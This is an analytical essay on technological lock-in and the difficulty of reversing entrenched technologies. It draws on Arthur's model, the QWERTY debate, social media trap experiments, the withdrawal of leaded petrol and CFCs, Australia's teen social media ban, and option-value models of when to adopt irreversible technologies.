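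Until one technology has such a lead, every R type who arrives adds one to A's lead and every S type takes one away. As *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains, the lead is then a random walk between two barriers, and the walk eventually ends at one of them. If an adopter who is exactly indifferent follows her own taste, the barriers are at leads of 21, and the walk takes 21 × 21 = 441 adopters on average. Which technology wins is a matter of luck, but an early lead of 5 raises A's chance from 50% to 62%.

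Arthur concluded that small historical events do not always average out and that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which technology wins. The winner also need not be the better technology. In a variant of the example, everyone values A at 10 and B at 8, but each earlier adopter of A adds 0.1 to its value and each earlier adopter of B adds 0.2. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after her. After 100 people, A is worth 20 to the next person, but B would be worth 28 if the same 100 had chosen it.

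He also held that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily change the outcome, though in the original example this depends on timing. Suppose A leads by 30 and the government pays 3 to anyone who chooses B. The S types go back to B, and each technology has an even chance of winning if the payments continue for long enough. But once A leads by more than 50, the same payment changes nobody's choice. The payment needed to attract an S type rises by 0.1 with every new adopter, so any fixed budget becomes too small to reverse the outcome after a definite number of adoptions.

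When the market locks in, the winner has about 230 users on average. Reliably detecting a harm to 1 user in 1,000 takes about 3,000 users, so lock-in will normally come long before the first warning. But if each earlier adopter adds only 0.01 to a technology's value, the lead needed for lock-in must exceed 200, and the average wait rises to 201 × 201, or about 40,000 adopters. By then the winner has some 20,000 users, and about twenty people have been harmed. Making the benefit of other users ten times weaker gives the society almost a hundred times as many adoptions in which to learn. So the model does not support the power premise in general. Whether lock-in comes before knowledge depends on how much people care about using what others use, compared with how much their tastes differ.

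The model makes lock-in easier than it often is in practice. It assumes that the benefit from earlier adopters grows without limit, but that benefit may level off. If it never exceeded 1.5, it could not outweigh a difference in taste of 2, and both technologies would survive. With constant or diminishing returns there is no lock-in either, and the market tends towards an even split. The model also assumes that nobody can switch later and that nobody owns A or B, although a real owner might cut prices early to win the market. However, Arthur found that lock-in can become more likely when people form rational expectations about what later adopters will choose.

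### The dispute over QWERTY

Economists have argued over whether markets have actually locked themselves into bad technologies, mostly using the typewriter keyboard as their example. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) began the dispute. In his account, the makers of early typewriters arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists then learned to type on that layout without looking, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and the layout outlived the jamming problem. He attributed this to three conditions: the keyboard and the typist's memory had to fit each other, costs fell as more people used the same system, and people could not recover what they had invested in learning a skill.

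David's example of a better layout was the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If those results were right, offices had passed up a profitable investment for decades.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard layout. They found the Navy's tests badly controlled and thought that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in them. They gave more weight to Earle Strong's 1956 study for the US General Services Administration. Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout, and they needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to recover their old speed. When they continued to practise alongside ten QWERTY typists, the QWERTY typists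 improved more. Later ergonomic research found at most a small advantage for Dvorak's layout. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY machines had beaten many rivals in the early years, some of them in public typing contests.

Strong's study compared two groups of ten typists, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few per cent and does not prove that QWERTY is as good as Dvorak's layout. But it could hardly have missed an improvement that paid for itself in ten days. QWERTY therefore still illustrates lock-in well, but it is a poor example of lock-in to something much worse, although writers still use it as one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* states that the market locked in inferior technologies with QWERTY and the VHS video recorder.

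In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis divided the claim that "history matters" into three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, early events decided the outcome but did no harm, as when a country drives on the left because it always has. In second-degree path dependence, people regret an outcome that is expensive to change, but they chose reasonably given what they knew at the time. In third-degree path dependence, a better outcome was known and achievable, but people still ended up with a worse one. They argued that only the third degree shows that a market has failed. They expected it to be rare, because anyone who can see a better arrangement can try to profit from it. For example, a manufacturer with a keyboard that paid for itself in ten days could have offered to retrain typists and shared the gains with their employers.

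This is a strong argument against the popular version of the QWERTY story, but it does not remove Collingridge's problem, which is an instance of second-degree path dependence. People who bought cars in 1908 could not have known that their choice would leave later generations with smog. Liebowitz and Margolis do not count such cases as inefficient because nobody could have done better with the knowledge available. But a society that proceeds in stages can partly decide how much it will know when it commits, so it can reduce the number of reasonable choices it later regrets.

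### When everyone would rather leave and nobody does

Social media may be an example of the third degree. In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, described in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). The experiments were designed to measure how much users valued TikTok and Instagram, compared first with leaving the platform by themselves and then with nobody on their campus having it.

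The students first stated how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer would then draw a random offer. If the offer was higher than the stated amount, the student would leave and receive the full offer, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Next, the researchers described a possible large study at the student's university and asked how much the student would need if the researchers had also asked the other participants to leave for payment. Finally, each student made a series of choices about whether all participants at the university would deactivate their accounts, to show how much money the student would give up, or require, for that to happen. One student, drawn at random, would decide for everyone. If that student went back to the platform, the deactivation would end for everyone and the student would receive nothing.

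| Average valuation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needed if the researchers had also asked the others to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| What a non-user would pay for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |

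*Y*(*d*, *s*) again stands for how a person fares, where *d* is 1 for users and *s* is the share of people who use the platform. The first row measures *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, *s*), which is $55 for TikTok, and the third row measures *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0), which is −$24. Subtracting the first from the third gives *Y*(0, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0) = −$79. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user was thus $79 worse off staying off it while others used it, but only $24 worse off using it, so they used it. The $79 figure is plausible, since students who were actually off TikTok would have paid $65 to get everyone else off it.

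Researchers usually value a free product by asking how much they would have to pay people to give it up, and by that measure both platforms benefit their users. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. They also ran the Instagram experiment for navigation apps, which do little to exclude non-users, and found that the average user would have needed a substantial payment to accept everyone losing them. It is therefore unlikely that the method produces negative valuations for any product.

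The evidence that the trap exists is stronger than the evidence of its size. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. The Instagram study included only 25 non-users. The large deactivation never took place, because the researchers needed to recruit two-thirds of the students at a university and did not reach that share at any of them. Students in the Instagram experiment had put the chance of it happening at 45% on average, so many of them treated the question as partly real. The payments only roughly matched students' answers to a hypothetical question about living in a world without the platform. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for their campus to leave TikTok for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have wanted a month's rest from the app without wanting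 it gone for good. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it, which was more than the share who would have paid. The median Instagram user would have needed to be paid about $10 to accept a general deactivation, so most users of that platform were not trapped.

The students who thought the campus would be better without the platform had used it long enough to judge how it affected them. But none of them could bring about the outcome they preferred, because leaving alone would have made them worse off than staying. Whether a change can still be reversed therefore depends on who is trying to reverse it. A student acting alone no longer could, except at a price of $55 a month. The campus acting together still could, and the average user would have paid for that to happen. The power premise holds here as a claim about how hard it is for individuals to leave, but fails as a claim about the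 cost to society of ending the technology's use.

The students probably could not escape the trap just by agreeing to leave. In Arthur's model, if everyone moved from A to B together, nobody would want to move back alone. But TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave after the researchers had supposedly asked the others to go, so many would be tempted to return once the rest had left. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the trap may resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by staying whatever the others do, and that merely helping people to coordinate might not solve it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the trap itself, because the students expected some others to stay and people outside the campus would have kept the app anyway. If they are right, a group that wants to reverse such a stage needs a rule it can enforce as well as a vote.

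In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have a reason to make life less pleasant for people who do not use their products, because this can raise demand. Their earlier study gives the example of Apple, whose phones show messages from other iPhones in blue bubbles and messages from other phones in green ones. The colours do not make the iPhone more useful, but they make people without one conspicuous. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore think the case for regulation is strongest for features that penalise non-users.

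The most awkward consequence for anyone judging a stage is that people may keep using something they would rather see gone. Continued use is the easiest thing to measure, and a government would naturally take it as a sign of approval. In the experiment, 92% of TikTok users wanted money to give it up, yet most of the same users would have paid to see it gone from their campus.

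## Technologies that were withdrawn after they had become entrenched

Societies have withdrawn technologies long after they became entrenched. Motorists all over the world used to buy leaded petrol, but no country sells it for cars today. Refrigerators used to run on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), but new ones don't. These cases count against Collingridge's power premise only if the withdrawals were cheap or quick, because he claimed that late control is costly and slow, not that it is impossible.

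### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors had a powerful new engine that "knocked" because the petrol in it ignited too early. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a history by Needleman and Gee published by the European Environment Agency, shows that the first warning came the year before. The chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably hang near the ground in busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked General Motors about this, Midgley replied that the company had thought seriously about the question but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would be free of detectable lead.

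In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and at least six more died at two other sites. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. At a Public Health Service conference the following year, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson opposed the additive and predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". The industry went ahead with leaded petrol, although ethanol also prevented knocking and experts had judged it cleaner. Ethanol would probably have been much less profitable for General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil, which had set up a joint company to make the lead additive.

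For several decades afterwards, almost all the research on leaded petrol came from the industry or from scientists it paid. The most influential was Robert Kehoe, whose mistaken limit for safe exposure gave Collingridge his "Kehoe" problem. Collingridge supervised John McEvoy's doctoral thesis on lead in petrol at Aston, completed shortly before *The Social Control of Technology* appeared. *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (McEvoy, 1979) reports that Kehoe thought lead harmful only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. People in British cities typically had 10 to 25. Kehoe also found up to 15 in Mexican villagers who lived far from any industry, and inferred that such levels were natural and safe. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the natural level was nearer 0.2.

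McEvoy thought that the evidence of harm at ordinary levels was barely circumstantial in most cases, and that conclusive proof might never come. But he saw that waiting for proof could make the damage irreversible, especially to children's intelligence. Nobody knew the benefits of cutting lead emissions, so he couldn't weigh them against the costs. Instead, he calculated what each way of cutting emissions would cost per microgram reduction in the average person's blood lead. A government could then treat the cheapest effective option as an insurance premium and decide whether to pay it. This is a practical way to decide under ignorance when one mistake is much easier to reverse than the other, as it was here, since refineries could have started adding lead again if it had turned out to be harmless.

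By the time McEvoy wrote, the United States was already phasing lead out, and it had begun for a different reason. In 1970 General Motors, the company that had put lead into petrol, announced that it would fit its new cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases by passing them over platinum. Lead ruins the platinum, so the company now needed lead-free petrol. Wilson and Horrocks's *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes the American rule of 1972 that required every filling station to have at least one lead-free pump, mainly to protect the converters. Rules limiting lead to protect health followed in 1973.

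The catalytic converter shows how the causes of entrenchment can also help a withdrawal. Complementary technologies normally hold an old technology in place, but converters complement unleaded petrol, so each new car fitted with one added to the demand for lead-free pumps. The rule about pumps mattered because few people would buy a car that they could refuel only in some towns. As old cars wore out, the demand for leaded petrol shrank without anyone having to scrap a car early. No one can say how long the United States would have kept leaded petrol if lead had not damaged the platinum in converters, but it might have been a long time, since leaded petrol had already been in use for nearly fifty years by 1970.

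That pressure was weaker in New Zealand. In 1974 the Clean Air Council, which advised the government, called for a reduction in lead in petrol. New Zealand's petrol then contained 0.84 grams of lead a litre, the most in the world. In 1981 the Toxic Substances Board recommended removing lead as soon as practicable. A member of parliament introduced a bill the next year, but the governing party scorned it. In 1983 the Ministry of Energy advised doing nothing until a national survey of blood lead had shown a need. A new government promised unleaded petrol in 1984. Regular petrol became unleaded in 1987, but premium petrol contained lead until September 1996.

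Wilson and Horrocks attribute New Zealand's delay in removing lead from petrol to lobbying by Associated Octel, which supplied the lead additive, to officials who would not act without proof, and to the lack of any agency with overall responsibility. Technical obstacles were partly the result of the delay. In the early 1980s, after two official bodies had recommended cutting lead, the owners of New Zealand's only refinery consulted the government and expanded it in a way that reduced its capacity to make unleaded petrol. The cost of going back, *c*(*t*), rose while officials waited for more evidence, but it never became very high. A 1988 study concluded that the benefits of reducing lead, such as less engine wear, would probably exceed the cost of converting completely by 1996. New Zealand's case is therefore much better evidence that withdrawing an entrenched technology is slow than that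 it is costly.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also invented CFCs, which manufacturers began to sell in the early 1930s. CFCs don't burn, have low toxicity and hardly react with other substances, so they were well suited to refrigerators and later to aerosol sprays, foams and air conditioning.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in reactions that leave it free to destroy more. Over Antarctica, clouds that form in extreme cold speed up this process, and a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the cold air in which it happens. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, so its loss affects everyone, including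 people who never used CFCs.

Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and ozone-depleting substances were its main cause (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025, *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*). Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every country later ratified it. The knowledge premise had held for CFCs for some forty years. Control was then slow, but not extremely slow. Thirteen years passed between the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone and the treaty, compared with about fifty between the first warning about leaded petrol and the first American restrictions.

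Substitutes help to explain this. Under the Protocol, manufacturers could change the gas inside new refrigerators with little effect on their customers. Developing countries also had later deadlines. But while the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced many of the older gases do not destroy ozone, some of them trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, according to *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Wang, 2026). In 2016, 29 years after the original treaty, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase HFCs down. According to Carbon News, the amendment has 164 ratifications and should prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. A withdrawal that depends on a substitute therefore starts a new stage, whose effects also have to be judged.

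The exemptions also caused problems. The Protocol did not cover ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators believed that only about 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in *Nature Communications* that found this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes.

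The ozone layer will take much longer to recover than the treaty took to negotiate. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The *Nature Communications* study estimates that the escaping chemicals could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), until about 2073. Adding 7 years to 2040 does not give 2073, so the study and the assessment probably measure recovery differently. American government scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The full report of the next international assessment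 is due at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year can easily mislead people about whether the Protocol is working. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. The Secretariat attributes the size mainly to an unusually strong and persistent polar vortex. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica respond much less to the weather. They peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole.

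### Australia's age limit for social media

In November 2024 Australia's parliament voted to keep children under 16 off social media, and the rule took effect on 10 December 2025. It covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts and can face penalties of up to A$54.6 million, according to Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online*. Children and their parents face no penalties. Unlike the withdrawals of lead and CFCs, the ban applies to one age group in one country, and the people it covers mostly want to keep the product. The government also acted while researchers were still arguing about how much social media harms children.

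*Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026) reports that by mid-January 2026 platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted more than 4.7 million accounts that they judged to belong to under-16s. However, a study published at the end of July by the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, suggests that children's use fell only slightly. According to *Αυστραλία*, a Greek news report on enikos.gr, the study found that almost 86% of children aged 10 to 15 used at least one of the restricted platforms before the rule, and more than 81% still did three months later. Daily use fell from about 60% to about 58%. About half of the children who kept their accounts said that no platform had ever checked their age. Some platforms asked children who had declared themselves under 16 to complete a further check, which let some of them back in.

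There was no obvious improvement by the summer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, reports another study, which found that 85% of children aged 12 to 15 were still using social media six months after the rule began. That figure is not directly comparable with the regulator's because it leaves out the youngest children.

The regulator also found no real change in the time children spent on sport, on the arts or with friends, and more than 65% of children said the rule had not affected their lives. Children used messaging apps and games more. The change in their use of AI chatbots was not statistically significant (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*). In the first three months, complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse did not clearly fall.

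The Australian data are good evidence about compliance but very weak evidence about what compliance would achieve, so they do not show that leaving social media does children no good. Only about 5% of children left. If leaving improved a child's wellbeing by 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a large effect, the average over all children would rise by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting so small a change, a researcher would need to survey about 39,000 children before the rule and another 39,000 after it.

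The children who did leave may also have ended up worst off. In the earlier notation, an age limit aims to move everyone from *Y*(1, *s*) to *Y*(0, 0), where nobody of that age is on the platforms. A child who leaves while 81% stay gets *Y*(0, *s*), which was by far the worst of the three for the American students in the TikTok study. An age limit that gets only one child in twenty to leave could therefore make those children unhappier, even if a complete one would make all children happier.

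Officials ask for patience with Australia's teen social media ban. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, compares it with compulsory seatbelts, which people in the 1970s said could not work. But a seatbelt protects the driver who wears it whatever other drivers do, while the benefit of leaving a social network depends partly on whether others leave too. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, points out in The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* that minimum drinking ages do not achieve full compliance either. The government plans to double the maximum penalty, so compliance may rise. However, the independent review of the law must begin within two years of its start, and if platforms do not enforce the rule properly until 2027, it will barely have applied for most of the period the reviewers examine.

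### Ending a practice and undoing its effects

The table compares the three cases. The dates for social media are less precise than the others because it spread under many names and no single warning stands out.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Social media for under-16s in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1923 | Early 1930s | Mid-2000s |
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1974 | 2010s |
| Governments accept evidence of harm | 1973 (United States), 1986 (New Zealand) | From 1985 | Researchers still disagree |
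| Decision | 1973 (United States), 1984 (New Zealand) | 1987 | 2024 |
| End of the practice | 1996 (New Zealand), 2021 (worldwide) | Nearly 99% complete by 2022 | Most children still use it |
| Return to the earlier state | Partial, and impossible for many of those exposed | About 2066 over the Antarctic | Unknown |

The last two rows differ greatly for lead and CFCs. The sale of leaded petrol for cars ended in 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop, but its effects continued. Needleman and Gee report that lead in children's blood fell quickly as lead in the air declined, but that concentrations in soils and sediments remain high. Lead's damage to a child's brain is mostly permanent and largely untreatable. Researchers now find such damage at or below 5 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood, which is a sixteenth of Kehoe's limit and less than a typical British city dweller had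 when McEvoy was writing.

How long an effect outlasts the practice that caused it depends on whether something accumulates. If *S* is the amount of a gas in the air, *E* the amount released each year, and *τ* a molecule's average lifetime, then *S* changes by *E* − *S*/*τ* each year. Suppose a country tries out a product for ten years, releasing 1,000 tonnes of gas a year, and then bans it. If the gas lasts one year on average, about 1,000 tonnes are in the air when the ban begins and 7 tonnes remain five years later. If it lasts fifty years, the ban begins with about 9,100 tonnes in the air, and 3,300 tonnes remain half a century later. Sales figures alone would not distinguish the two trials. Permanent brain damage does not diminish after a ban, so its *τ* is in effect infinite.

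A stage has two reversal windows, one for ending the practice and one for undoing its effects, and the first can stay open long after the second has closed. Leaded petrol could still be withdrawn throughout the twentieth century, as its eventual withdrawal shows. But the effects on a child who breathed the fumes in 1955 became irreversible within a few years, decades before most governments had judged the matter. Similarly, a council can reopen a street in a day, but it cannot give a shopkeeper back the business she lost during the trial. The condition *J* < *R* must therefore use the window for the effects whenever people care mainly about the effects.

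The lasting harm from lead and CFCs only partly supports Collingridge's power premise. The premise concerns control of the technology, and governments did eventually control both. But their success doesn't show that late control is good enough, because it stopped further harm without repairing the harm already done.

### What was missing in the case of lead

The history of lead counts more heavily against the knowledge premise. By 1925, when leaded petrol had been on sale for two years, ethanol was available as an alternative, a large state had banned the lead additive, and a physiologist had told the public health authorities how the poisoning was likely to progress. People knew enough while control was still easy, but the industry went ahead anyway.

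In defence of the knowledge premise, experts in 1925 knew that large doses of lead were harmful but only suspected that small ones were, and McEvoy still thought the evidence inconclusive in 1979. But the standard of proof should depend on what people would have to give up. A serious suspicion was enough to justify stopping because there was another way to prevent knocking, just as it was enough with DES, whose benefit a trial had failed to find. The ignorance was also partly due to how the research was done. For decades, hardly any independent researchers studied low-level exposure. The animal tests that reassured the public in 1924 used too few animals for too short a time, and the Bureau of Mines had agreed to submit its drafts to the additive's manufacturer for approval.

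Henderson may seem somewhat more prescient in hindsight than he was. Needleman and Gee quote the warnings that proved right, but their history doesn't show how many equally confident warnings about other products in the 1920s proved wrong. A government that had acted on every one would have banned some harmless things. That is a reason to prefer precautions that do little harm if the warning is wrong, such as choosing the cleaner of two additives, but hardly a reason to ignore a warning about a substance that had just killed workers who made it.

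Leaded gasoline is a more discouraging case for staged change than CFCs. A longer trial or better instruments might help a society that lacks knowledge. In 1925, however, the United States already had a warning about leaded gasoline, an alternative to it and an early chance to act, but no independent body had the power to refuse its approval.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Counting known cases is an unreliable way to estimate how often societies manage to withdraw an entrenched technology, because people write histories of technologies that did serious harm and seldom of those that did none or that somebody quietly corrected in the first year. Lead and CFCs would suggest that societies usually succeed, while the car and fossil fuels would suggest the opposite.

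Well-known cases can give a misleading estimate of how often harmful technologies become locked in. Suppose, as an invented example, that a society adopts 1,000 technologies and 100 turn out to be seriously harmful. Makers or regulators correct 50 of these early, and nobody remembers them. The other 50 become entrenched. Society later withdraws 10, keeps 30 despite knowing about the harm, and never recognises the harm done by the last 10. A historian who studies the 40 entrenched technologies known to be harmful would conclude that 75% are locked in, while a reader who knows only the famous withdrawals would put the rate at zero. The actual rate is 40% of the harmful technologies, or 4% of all technologies.

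Onakpoya and colleagues' list of withdrawn medicines is far more systematic than a handful of famous stories, but it is also no guide to how many harmful medicines stayed on sale. To estimate an unbiased rate of withdrawal, researchers would need a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every fuel additive that went on sale in the 1920s or every medicine that a regulator approved in a given year, and would then have to follow each item for decades.

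The cases can still refute a claim that entrenched technologies are never withdrawn, and they can suggest why some withdrawals are easier. A fairly small number of refineries and chemical companies controlled the supply of lead and CFCs, and their customers could get nearly the same service from a replacement. Social media also has few suppliers, but a rival product can't offer teenagers the peers they have on Instagram. Three cases are too few to show that this difference is decisive, but Australia's reviewers could check whether children leave social media more readily in schools where most of their classmates have already left.

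## Whether to wait, try or adopt when a step cannot be undone

Governments eventually took lead out of petrol, but they could not undo the harm it had already done to children. When a technology's effects are permanent, the most important decision is the initial one, whether to adopt it, try it on a small scale or wait. A stage that nobody can undo has a reversal window of zero, so it fails the condition *J* < *R* however quickly people can judge it. It may still be worth taking if it is small and helps people decide whether to take the next one. Since the 1970s economists have worked out when this is so, and much depends on whether people can learn by waiting or only by using the technology.

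### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can dam a valley now, dam it in ten years or leave it alone. Over the first ten years, a dam would be worth £1 million more than the undisturbed valley. After that, the dam would be worth £10 million, and the undisturbed valley would be worth either £14 million or £4 million, with equal probability, depending on whether a plant that grows only there yields a useful medicine. Botanists will know whether it does within the first ten years.

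A planner who compares averages will build at once, because the dam brings £11 million in total and the untouched valley is worth £9 million on average. But a government that waits can choose after the botanists report. It will keep the valley if it proves to be worth £14 million and otherwise build the dam, for an average of £12 million. Waiting is better by £1 million on average, even though the government loses ten years of the dam's benefits and is not especially averse to risk.

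A planner who did not account for the botanists would value waiting at only £10 million, the value of a dam built later. The missing £2 million is the option value, the extra value of keeping later choices open while information is still arriving. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), where he showed that replacing an uncertain future with its average biases the decision towards the irreversible option.

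Option value exists only if the news could change the decision. If the medicine could raise the valley's worth to no more than £9.5 million, the government would build regardless of what the botanists found, and waiting would gain it nothing. The government must also be free to act on the news. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), Gaurav Tewari, an investor who has modelled when firms should adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management literature that a series of decisions contains a real option only if the right to act later is credible, the possible loss is limited and a genuine decision remains.

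Waiting can also close options. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a neighbouring town will build on the only suitable site for the dam before the botanists finish. A government that waits still gets £14 million if the plant proves valuable. Otherwise it gets £10 million with probability 1 − *p* and £4 million with probability *p*. The average is £(12 − 3*p*) million, so waiting is worse than building at once if *p* is above a third. Something similar happened in New Zealand, where the country's refinery lost some of its capacity to make unleaded petrol while officials waited for proof about lead.

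Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) shows that the prospect of learning does not always favour a smaller first step. In an example in the spirit of the paper, a company must decide now whether to add a second vaccine production line, which costs £3 million and has no resale value. Staff and materials for the line will cost £4 million next year. Its output will sell for £12 million if there is an epidemic and nothing otherwise, with even odds. If the company must commit to the £4 million before it knows whether there will be an epidemic, it expects to lose £1 million on the line and will not build it. If it will find out first, it can spend the £4 million only in an epidemic. It then expects to gain 0.5 × (12 − 4) − 3, or £1 million, so the prospect of better information leads it to make the larger irreversible investment.

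The two steps differ in how they affect the company's or the government's ability to respond. The dam removes the option of keeping the valley, while the production line makes it possible to meet the epidemic. A planner therefore cannot conclude that caution means doing less of a stage just because the stage is irreversible.

### When time alone brings knowledge

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies option value to technologies that might spread through a whole economy, with generative AI as the main example. In its model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. A sector that is using the new technology when the disaster strikes may be unable to switch back. Before then it can switch freely, so it would discover that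 it was stuck only once it wanted to switch back.

Let μ be the probability that society gives to a disaster, at a time when none has happened yet. If the technology is dangerous, the disaster arrives at a rate of λ a year, so λ = 0.1 means ten years on average. Society's belief then changes at the rate

dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ).

The right-hand side is negative because each quiet year makes people more confident. The belief falls fastest when people are most unsure and hardly moves when they are nearly certain either way. A belief that starts at 20% falls to about 8% after ten quiet years.

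The equation does not include the number of users, because the model assumes that people learn at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, but they defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The assumption is most plausible for a society that can watch others use the technology. A small country can learn about a medicine by waiting while a larger one tries it, but the larger country cannot do the same.

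It is best for society that a sector adopts the new technology when

α*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > μλη [ *Q*<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − *g*<sub>O</sub>) − (α − δ)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − *g*<sub>N</sub>) ].

The symbols, apart from μ and λ, have these meanings:

- *Q*<sub>O</sub> and *Q*<sub>N</sub> are the qualities of the old and new technologies. A sector produces *Q*<sub>O</sub> a year with the old one.
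- α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, which produces α*Q*<sub>N</sub> a year with it.
- *g*<sub>O</sub> and *g*<sub>N</sub> are the yearly growth rates of the two qualities.
- δ is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of *Q*<sub>N</sub>.
- η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.
- ρ is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which society values later output less than present output.

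The left-hand side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes and traps the sector, and the bracket is what a trapped sector would lose, which is the old technology's output plus the net damage from the new one. Dividing by ρ − *g* adds up all the future years. At a discount rate of 5%, a yearly amount that grows at 3% is worth 50 times its first value, and one that grows at 4% is worth 100 times.

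Suppose that α = 1, δ = 2, η = 0.5, λ = 0.1, ρ = 5% and *g*<sub>O</sub> = 1%, that the new technology starts 1.2 times as good as the old one and grows at 3%, and that people begin with μ = 0.2. If the old technology produces 1 unit a year at the start, adopting the new one would gain the sector 0.2 units in the first year. A trapped sector would lose old output worth 25 units and suffer net damage worth 60. The chance of being trapped is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1% a year, so the expected loss is 0.85 units a year. This exceeds the gain, so the sector should wait. After about nine years without a disaster, people put the risk of disaster at 9%, the new technology is 44% better than the old one, and adoption becomes worthwhile.

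If the new technology grows at 4% instead, the sector should wait for about twelve years. By then the new technology is 70% better than the old one and people put the risk at only 7%. The table gives the best waiting times for sectors that differ only in potential damage.

| Yearly damage after a disaster (δ) | New technology grows at 3% | New technology grows at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the sector's output | 1 year | 1 year |
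| Twice the output | 9 years | 12 years |
| Five times the output | 18 years | 22 years |

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth delays adoption. Damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so a trapped sector does more harm each year if the technology improves faster. Faster growth also gives the distant future more weight relative to the next few years, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit, and avoiding the trap matters more than starting early.

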